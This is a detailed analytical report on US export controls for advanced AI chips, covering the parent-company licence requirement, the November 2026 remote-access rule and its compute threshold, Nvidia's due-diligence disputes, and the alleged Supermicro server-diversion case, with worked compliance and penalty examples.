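In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the parent requirement for the most powerful chips into it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the requirement now sits among controls that impose strict liability, so a seller can break them without knowing or suspecting anything. A seller deceived by a forged ownership chart has still exported without a licence. BIS wrote its "know your customer" guidance for rules that depend on knowledge, so a seller can't count on it as a defence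 here. A record of careful checks should still help when BIS decides whether to bring a case and how large a penalty to seek.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The parent requirement was by then part of that rule, so companies began to ask whether it had lapsed too. A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that sellers still needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies because this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the statement also covered servers containing the chips.

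#### Whether there had been a gap

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of the administration spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had let Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had been circulating in Washington since 29 May. Only a little over 12 months passed between the two BIS announcements, although Tech Times says the loophole lasted nearly 18.

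*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) records that exporters doubted whether the parent requirement had survived, but they had good reasons to think it had. Miller Chevalier's *Trade compliance flash* concluded after the May 2025 announcement that the controls had returned to their December 2024 state, which included the parent requirement. BIS's May 2025 guidance also told sellers to treat an unknown ultimate parent as a red flag, which suggests that the agency still considered the parent's location important.

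But BIS also said in the 2026 statement that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. This suggests it thought some operators had bought chips under a misunderstanding. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide", so an operator can't be sure it qualifies. The firm adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had just found that BIS never properly notified Congress of its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

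The requirement probably stayed in force throughout that year, although people were no longer confident that BIS would enforce it. A seller that shipped then may still face a penalty.

### A Singapore buyer with a Chinese grandparent

Suppose a Singapore company orders 500 of Nvidia's most powerful chips from a local distributor, which buys servers containing them from a server maker. A British Virgin Islands holding company owns the Singapore company, and a group headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company. Because the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies.

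| Party | What it must find out | What it may take on trust if there is no red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Who owns the buyer, right to the top; where the chips will run, and for what | The buyer's signed statements about use and location |
| Server maker | Whom the distributor is buying for, and where that customer's ultimate parent is | The distributor's account of its customer |
| Nvidia | Whom the server maker is supplying, if the order is for a known customer or something looks wrong | The server maker's assurance that it will follow the EAR |

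Only the distributor deals directly with the buyer, so it does most of the screening. If the buyer names the Shenzhen group as its parent, the distributor must apply for a licence or decline the order, whatever else the buyer explains. If the buyer leaves the question about its parent blank, that is a red flag, and the distributor has to ask again and stop the sale if it gets no answer.

The case is more awkward if the buyer names only the British Virgin Islands company as its parent. The statement is true, but a holding company there often has no staff or business of its own, so the distributor should ask who owns it. If the buyer then lies convincingly, the distributor doesn't know about the Chinese parent but has still made an unlicensed sale, on Hogan Lovells' reading. The buyer has broken the EAR's ban on misrepresentation.

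The server maker needs the end customer's details as well as the distributor's name, because the distributor won't be running the 500 chips itself. It can normally accept the details the distributor provides. The chips need about a megawatt of power at most, so the order wouldn't trigger the extra scrutiny that BIS recommends for sites above 10 megawatts.

Nvidia's position depends on how the order reached it. If the server maker bought the chips for general stock, Nvidia had no particular end user to check. But if Nvidia's engineers helped the Singapore company plan its cluster and learned about the Shenzhen group, BIS could treat Nvidia as having known about it too, even though its invoice went to the server maker.

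### What a violation can cost

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount that started at $300,000 and rises with inflation, whichever is greater. The 500 chips in the example would cost about $21 million, at roughly $3 million for a rack of 72, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $42 million. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in US exports, which could be worse than the fine for a distributor of American servers. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

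BIS also warned in the May 2025 guidance that it may add a foreign company to the Entity List for training AI models that could support China's military intelligence, even if the company has broken no rule.

Companies can violate export rules by knowingly selling to a disguised customer or by misreading which products the rules cover, as two cases from elsewhere in the chip and computer hardware industry show. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer's name was a cover for the university. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei. Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei but had misread how far US rules covered drives made abroad. Its two main competitors had already stopped selling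 to Huawei.

### Nvidia's duty to know its buyers

Nvidia's critics say the law required it to know who was buying its chips, while its defenders answer that no vendor can trace chips to the end of a long resale chain. Jensen Huang made the defenders' case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he stressed to the chairman, Tim Scott, how many companies handle a chip after Nvidia sells it. On this view, Nvidia could comply fully with export law while others further along the chain smuggled its chips.

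Senator Andy Kim asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to tenants with links to China's military. Huang answered that identifying end users was hard "because obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The text of the rules largely supports him on tenants. Before November 2026, no general rule required a chip vendor to trace every chip to the person using it, and Nvidia could accept what its buyers said unless there was a red flag.

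The argument is weaker for the neoclouds themselves. Huang also testified that he first met Megaspeed's then head in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia hosted for new cloud customers in Southeast Asia, according to Decoding Fox News. Megaspeed may have bought its servers from someone else, but Nvidia's sales staff knew the company, and whatever they learned about it could count as Nvidia's knowledge.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it believed was sending them on to China or planned to. This assurance is narrower than it sounds, because the EAR doesn't use belief as its test. A company that saw a high probability of diversion and avoided looking further could truthfully say it had never believed diversion was happening. That doesn't show that Nvidia behaved this way, and a Justice Department official told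 Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Senators also asked how Nvidia had checked Megaspeed. Huang told Chris Van Hollen that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with its shipping records and found nothing to support the claims of diversion. But he also said in that exchange, transcribed by Decoding Fox News, that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports". He told Senator Ruben Gallego that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with Singaporean ownership. If that is right, the parent requirement did not apply to sales to Megaspeed, but this does not show where the chips went afterwards. Any affiliate that received chips would need its own ownership check.

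Geraghty (2026) argues in *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* that companies must ask questions, verify information and refrain from suspicious transactions. Geraghty is right that a seller can't ignore suspicious circumstances, but he omits that under the "know your customer" guidance, the duty to verify begins with a red flag. His claim is more accurate for the period after May 2025, when BIS's new red flags covered nearly every buyer. Similarly, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, that controls work only if companies "aggressively monitor their supply chains". Such monitoring may be good policy, but the EAR did not impose it as a general duty.

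A criticism from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is more damaging because it concerns Nvidia's direct customers. According to Raw Story's *'Willfully blind'* (2026), he says Nvidia kept selling to a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. If so, Nvidia can't blame the length of the supply chain, since it could have checked the subsidiary's parent before the first shipment.

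A sale to a company with a known Chinese parent does not always need a licence. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites a CBS News investigation that found a Chinese-owned California company among Nvidia's "preferred partners". The licence requirement based on a buyer's parent covers destinations outside the United States, so it does not apply to a delivery within California. The company may need a licence if it then sends the chips abroad. If Nvidia knew that the company would export them without a required licence, the original sale would be unlawful too.

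Whether Nvidia broke the rules over Megaspeed therefore depends heavily on what information its staff received, and when. General news stories about smuggling do not point to a particular buyer, but a warning that named Megaspeed would have been a red flag, and Nvidia would have had to resolve it before selling the company anything more. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

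## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could lawfully rent one abroad. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover computing power supplied over a network, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, a server shipped to Malaysia was an export to Malaysia, even if a tenant then logged in from Shenzhen.

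The remote-access rule requires a licence from anyone who ships the chips abroad, or passes them on once they are there, if they know that the chips will serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Logging in to the chips still does not count as an export. Wiley says the rule substantially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

BIS issued the terms in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication but BIS can still amend it after reading public comments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual consultation beforehand. According to the department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access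 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS has to interpret and enforce a text that it apparently did not draft.

### The licence for chips that serve Chinese companies

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere abroad, in Norway as much as in Malaysia. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

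The new control depends on what the seller knows, whereas the older requirement depends on the buyer's parent company. The seller therefore has a defence if a neocloud lies convincingly about its tenants, but probably not if the neocloud lies about its parent.

The customer lists that Nvidia demands help it spot sales that need a licence, but, awkwardly, they also give it knowledge it might otherwise have lacked. Refusing to look at the lists would be no safer, because deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge.

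The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so if a Japanese reseller rents chips and sublets them to a developer in Beijing, the chips still count as serving a Chinese company.

BIS is less clear about how to count several Chinese tenants. It refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, no single tenant comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the threshold as an aggregate for the data centre, and a cautious operator would add all ten together.

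#### Which vendors it binds

The control depends on a chip's export classification, which depends mostly on its performance, so it covers AMD's and Google's chips on the same terms as Nvidia's. It also binds server makers, distributors and anyone else who exports or passes on the chips. A cloud company that designs its own chips is exporting when it ships them to its data centre in Ireland, even if it never sells them, so it has to consider who will use that site.

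A seller cannot avoid the rule by building the chip into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available here. The rule also keeps the worldwide reach of an older provision that applies the EAR to chips made abroad with US technology. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so without that provision much of the market would fall outside the control.

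### How many chips make 12 million TPP

BIS introduced TPP in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This counts as two operations on a datasheet, which is why the formula includes a 2. A datasheet's figure already includes that 2, so it only has to be multiplied by the bit length.

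Using a chip's advertised speed can give the wrong TPP, because manufacturers often quote a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data. TPP uses the lower speed without that shortcut. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result from any of them.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the shortcut. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so it takes about 760 chips to reach 12,000,000. The table shows the same calculation for an AMD chip and for the Blackwell Ultra chips in Nvidia's GB300 rack, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

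| Chip | Peak operations per second, in trillions | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 8 | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | about 15,000 | 4 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

A Chinese company would reach the threshold by renting fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Because the threshold stays the same as chips improve, the company can rent fewer chips of each new generation before someone needs a licence.

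TPP also overstates Blackwell Ultra's advantage for some purposes. The chip scores so highly because it is very fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. Much training uses 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A tenant with 200 Blackwell Ultras has reached the limit with the equivalent of only about 500 H100s for 16-bit training.

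#### Linked data centres

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, so an operator can't stay under it simply by dividing a Chinese tenant's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s in Osaka and another 400 in Tokyo, and runs both sites as one cloud region, the total of 800 puts the provider over the limit.

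Large cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between sites, so a large part of a global network might count as linked. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they offer Chinese customers from the rest. This would make that computing power easier to count, but it could also help an operator avoid the rule by running several isolated sites, each just below the threshold.

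### After the chips have arrived

The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. Under the EAR, a change in an item's use within one foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move.

Suppose a Japanese operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for Japanese tenants and in March 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The rental would take the site over the threshold, so the owner or operator would need to get a licence first. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original export. The rule therefore treats a neocloud that bought its servers second-hand the same as one that bought them from Dell.

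Operators that were already above the threshold before 19 November 2026 have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". The wording is vague, but the threat is serious because AI chips age quickly and a neocloud that cannot buy the next generation will struggle to compete. Operators must have the licence, not just have applied for it, by the deadline, and BIS controls how long that takes.

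The rule's 90-day period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale. Johnson describes it more broadly, as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese companies can still rent more than 12,000,000 TPP for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS says it allows this because these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

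The exception could greatly benefit ByteDance and Alibaba, whose apps and shops rely on recommendations. But it depends on what a tenant does with the chips, which is harder to check than who the tenant is, because the same servers can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator relying on the exception needs a way to monitor use, such as a contract that limits what the tenant can do and gives the operator a right to audit. If the operator learns that the tenant has switched to training models, the change probably requires a licence.

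### What "robust due diligence" covers

BIS says that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the control. The only subject BIS names explicitly for these checks is any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The duty also covers foreign chip factories, under separate provisions about who designs the chips they make.

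This is wider than the licence test. If a Chinese fund owns 30% of a Singapore startup and the founders own the rest, the startup's ultimate parent is probably not Chinese, and renting chips to it would not count towards the threshold. But the data centre should still find out about the fund, because a minority owner may control a company through voting rights or board seats.

Besides ownership, a seller applying the rule has to ask how much computing power Chinese companies will receive, whether the customer's sites are linked, and whether any tenant will pass its access on to someone else. For an existing data centre, these questions come up again whenever a new tenant arrives or an old one expands.

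BIS had already set a similar condition in a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which required recipients to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule extends that kind of checking to data centres in countries where buyers could previously get chips without such a condition.

### Licences for five countries

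The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them. This applies whoever the tenants are, so a supplier needs a licence even for a Malaysian neocloud with only Malaysian tenants. BIS's summary of the requirement gives no minimum quantity. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

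These five join the countries covered by the October 2023 licence requirements, which the new rule formally restores, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the country licence if the company shipping or transferring the chips reports the transaction. A US cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia with a report, while a local competitor must wait for a licence. The exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so the US company must still count its Chinese tenants.

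| Data centre | Computing power for Chinese companies | Country licence? | Remote-access licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | None | No, but the seller must report | No |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | 2,000 H100s for one developer | No, but the seller must report | Yes |
| Japanese neocloud in Japan | 500 H100s for one developer | No | No |
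| Japanese neocloud in Japan | 2,000 H100s for one developer | No | Yes |

The country licences immediately affected supply. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia's pause on deliveries to four of the countries extended to servers from Dell and Supermicro.

### How the legal test differs from the 51% rule

Nvidia's 51% rule limits the share of a cloud provider's business that can be Chinese, while the law limits the amount of computing power. An operator can therefore pass either test and fail the other. The difference is clearest outside the five countries, where no country licence applies.

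An operator in Japan that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese firms would fail the 51% rule if Nvidia counts chips, because its business would be 60% Chinese. But 600 H100s amount to about 9.5 million TPP, so the remote-access rule would not require a licence.

A larger operator might have 50,000 H100s and rent 2,000 of them to one Chinese developer. Only 4% of its chips would serve a Chinese customer, so it would easily pass Nvidia's test. But those 2,000 chips total about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold, so supplying them for that purpose would require a licence.

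The two limits are equal for a fleet of about 1,550 H100s, because 49% of that number is 760, the law's threshold. Nvidia's 51% rule is stricter for smaller fleets, and the law is stricter for larger ones. With Blackwell Ultra chips, the limits are equal at about 410 chips, or fewer than six racks. Most commercial neoclouds are probably larger than that, so the law now restricts them more than Nvidia's rule does. ByteDance's reported arrangement for 36,000 chips through Aolani Cloud would be about 47 times the law's threshold even if each chip were no faster than an H100.

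Even if BIS licensed a large operator to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, Nvidia could still refuse to sell to that operator under the 51% rule if those companies made up most of its business.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and government pre-approval

The remote-access rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The older rule would have let close allies buy chips freely, blocked nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries, and limited sales to most other countries. Each country in this last group would have had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, although approved companies could have built beyond it. The rule would also have controlled exports of the most advanced AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

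In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the planned replacement a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". That fairly describes the country licences, which apply the same kind of control to far fewer countries. Poland and Switzerland, for example, were in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier but are not among the five. The remote-access control is different. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power Malaysia could install, even if only Malaysians used it, whereas § 744.24 sets no limit on a country's total and depends on how much goes to Chinese companies.

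The older rule also let large operators seek approval in advance as "validated end users". The US government had run a programme of that name for other goods since 2007 and opened it to data centres in 2024. An operator applied to BIS, and if officials approved it after a review, suppliers could ship to its approved sites without a separate licence for each order.

The AI Diffusion Rule split validated end user approval into two types. The US government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* explains that a universal validated end user could build data centres around the world, except in D:5 countries and Macau, on a single authorisation. It had to limit how much of its computing power was in each place. A national validated end user had approval for particular countries. BIS has now largely removed the rule, so an operator should not plan on using either type.

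An advantage of government pre-approval is that a validated end user could use it with any supplier, including AMD and Dell. Nvidia's approved list covers only purchases from Nvidia, and the new licences normally cover only particular transactions. But the government's review was demanding, and it suited large companies with established security and compliance departments much better than a neocloud building its first site.

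### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology directly. BIS would no longer have to rely on conditions attached to the export or transfer of a chip.

The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) included it among pending legislation. If the Senate does not pass the same text before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

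The Act would matter most for data centres inside the United States. § 744.24 does not apply to a server that stays in the country, because the server is never exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia on a scale that would require a licence if the chips were in Japan. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed such rentals under both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is a large gap in a policy meant to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power, though US authorities can investigate a data centre on their own territory much more easily than one abroad.

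### Objections to the rule

The rule has strong support in Congress. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, committee chair John Moolenaar called it an important step in closing loopholes China had exploited for years. Lawyers and other commentators have raised specific objections, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

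Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way operators add up linked sites as matters for industry comment. BIS uses a threshold because it wants to control computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models, which could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With about 760 H800s, roughly the number that reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, the same work would take about five months. V3 is now far behind the best models, so the threshold seems low enough to obstruct frontier training while leaving room for much ordinary research.

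The rule is weaker against a customer that rents from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 without any operator exceeding the limit. Training one large model across ten sites would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model for millions of users would not be, because each site can answer requests independently. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use, although BIS wants to control both.

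The rule is also difficult to enforce. BIS has to learn what tenants are doing in data centres around the world, and to penalise a seller under § 744.24 it must show that the seller had knowledge. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether the government would achieve more by enforcing the existing controls better. BIS seems to be responding by pressuring other governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements. That could lead Singapore or Malaysia to inspect data centres more closely, but it gives BIS no direct view of who is using them.

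BIS says it chose the five countries because they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times points out that BIS gives no evidence for each country. The objection has some force, because the list doesn't match other accounts of where diversion occurs. Japan, one of the three countries where Nvidia concentrated its checks in July, is not on it. The US government may trust Japan's export controls more, or may not want to offend a close ally. Without published evidence, a Brazilian or Thai buyer can't tell what its government would have to change to get its country off the list.

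The objection with the most immediate consequences comes from Morrison Foerster, which says the rule includes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave operators good reason to think such rentals were generally lawful. If BIS now argues that some of those projects needed a licence all along, their operators could face penalties for business they did before the rule existed. An operator that applies for a licence by the February deadline may also have to describe that business to BIS, which could penalise it.

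## How chips slip past screening, and what checks after delivery add

The US server maker Supermicro had a compliance team, collected documents about who would use its servers, and audited at least one large customer's warehouse. US prosecutors say that this customer's servers had already gone to China and that it had filled the warehouse with replicas. The case helps show the limits of screening because the court papers cover one buyer from its first orders through the later inspections.

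### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 using false documents that named it as the end user, and at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Caro recalls that Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's buyers "monitor themselves very carefully".

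These are allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, but Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said the defendants had violated its policies.

Prosecutors say a senior executive and a regional manager helped the buyer prepare its story, which is probably why the buyer passed the check on end-user documents. A compliance team relies on sales staff to notice when a customer's story makes no sense.

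A check on the buyer's electricity supply might have exposed it. A server with eight chips costs $600,000 or less, so $2.5 billion buys at least 4,000 servers, which would need about 40 megawatts at full load. Few companies have a data centre that size, and those that do can show a power contract. BIS has listed failure to confirm a site's power and cooling as a red flag since May 2025, but many of the servers had probably shipped by then.

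The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared thousands of non-working replicas for the audit and reused some for the inspection. The inspectors on either visit would have uncovered the fraud if they had switched on servers chosen at random.

### The orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice says in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that he used his companies to hide that the servers he ordered were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

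Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and press reports, says the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. If that is right, the hold worked against orders in Megaspeed's own name but did not end its demand for servers. The Japanese company could pass an ownership check, but a seller that asked who was paying for the servers and who had agreed to rent them would have had a better chance of finding Megaspeed.

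Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after the server maker's hold. The reporting does not show whether the server maker had told Nvidia about the hold. Another seller that relied on Nvidia's list would have had no warning during those months.

The charges also help explain why Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites, according to Huang, found nothing wrong. If other companies ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf, Nvidia's shipping records would not list those servers under Megaspeed's name. Nvidia could then have found every chip it expected while others went to China.

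Sellers can't easily detect fraud run by their own managers, but those managers' colleagues may notice it. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who tell BIS about illegal exports. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

### Smaller cases

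A week after the first Supermicro charges, prosecutors charged a Chinese national and two Americans with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI* (2026) reports that they allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of servers from a California company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* says the servers were Supermicro's and that the indictment doesn't accuse the company of anything. An order for Thailand would have passed a check of the destination country, since most sales there needed no licence at the time. Confirming the order directly with the supposed user in Thailand would have been a better test.

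The Justice Department announced a different kind of case in November 2025. Prosecutors in Florida alleged that four people had exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Janford Realtor, a company that had never taken part in a property deal. Because the company was in Florida, the sale to it was domestic and needed no export licence. Asking why an estate agent wanted 400 AI chips would have raised suspicion, but one of the accused ran the business that allegedly supplied them. The chips sold for a few million dollars, too little to stand out in Nvidia's accounts.

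### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because researchers know only about the smuggling that prosecutors, journalists or careless sellers have exposed. They have to guess at the rest.

The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Working from indirect evidence such as press reports of smuggling, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even if all of those were H100s, they would amount to less than 5% of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. But 140,000 H100s would be about 184 times the amount that triggers the remote-access rule at a single data centre, so a leak that is small for Nvidia can still be very valuable to Chinese developers.

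The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped exports of the H20. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and counted only the trade its reporters could document.

A third estimate comes from the Supermicro indictment. If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $600,000, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 contained between 6,800 and 13,600 chips. Those weeks fall within the Financial Times' three months, and this one buyer would account for about half of the newspaper's total. Either the reporters and prosecutors counted some of the same shipments, or the true total was well above $1 billion.

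If the allegations are true, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 looks too low for 2025, because one buyer could have moved about 10,000 chips in less than a month. The trade may have grown between those years. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether Nvidia's stricter checks in 2026 have reduced the trade.

### What the price gap implies

Prices give some idea of how hard the chips are to get in China. In October 2026, a system with Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly cost about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million on China's black market. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, calls the system a "rack", but $600,000 is far too low for one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so it was probably an eight-chip server.

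The gap between prices in China and abroad shows that the controls have some effect. If smugglers could deliver as many chips as they liked, competition between them would push the Chinese price down towards the price abroad. In mid-2025 the Financial Times put the Chinese premium for the previous type of server, the B200, at about 50%. In October 2026 the premium for the B300 was more than 350%. Demand in China has surely grown too, but black-market supply has not kept up.

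The same gap is also a strong incentive to smuggle. Suppose a smuggler buys ten systems for $6 million. If the authorities seize seven, the other three still sell for $8.4 million. The smuggler loses money only if at least eight are seized. The maximum civil penalty, twice the transaction's value, would lower that threshold if applied to every seized system, but the smuggler could still lose five of the ten and come out about $2 million ahead.

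This calculation leaves out the costs of transport, bribes and middlemen. It also leaves out the risk of prison, which probably deters people more than fines do. But Chang and Shao are out of reach of the US courts, and the threat of prison deters people much less if they never intend to travel to the United States.

The margin also makes screening less effective, because a buyer who stands to gain $2.2 million on each system can afford a real office, a plausible website and a partly filled data centre. Each additional check that relies on appearances raises the cost of smuggling, but the margin can cover a lot of that cost. If stricter screening reduces the supply of smuggled chips, it will also raise their price in China, and with it the reward for anyone who still gets through.

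### Why most flagged buyers are honest

Even an accurate check flags many honest buyers if diverters are rare. In a hypothetical example, a seller has 1,000 buyers, 30 of them diverters. Its check catches 80% of the diverters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Honest buyers | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| All buyers | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

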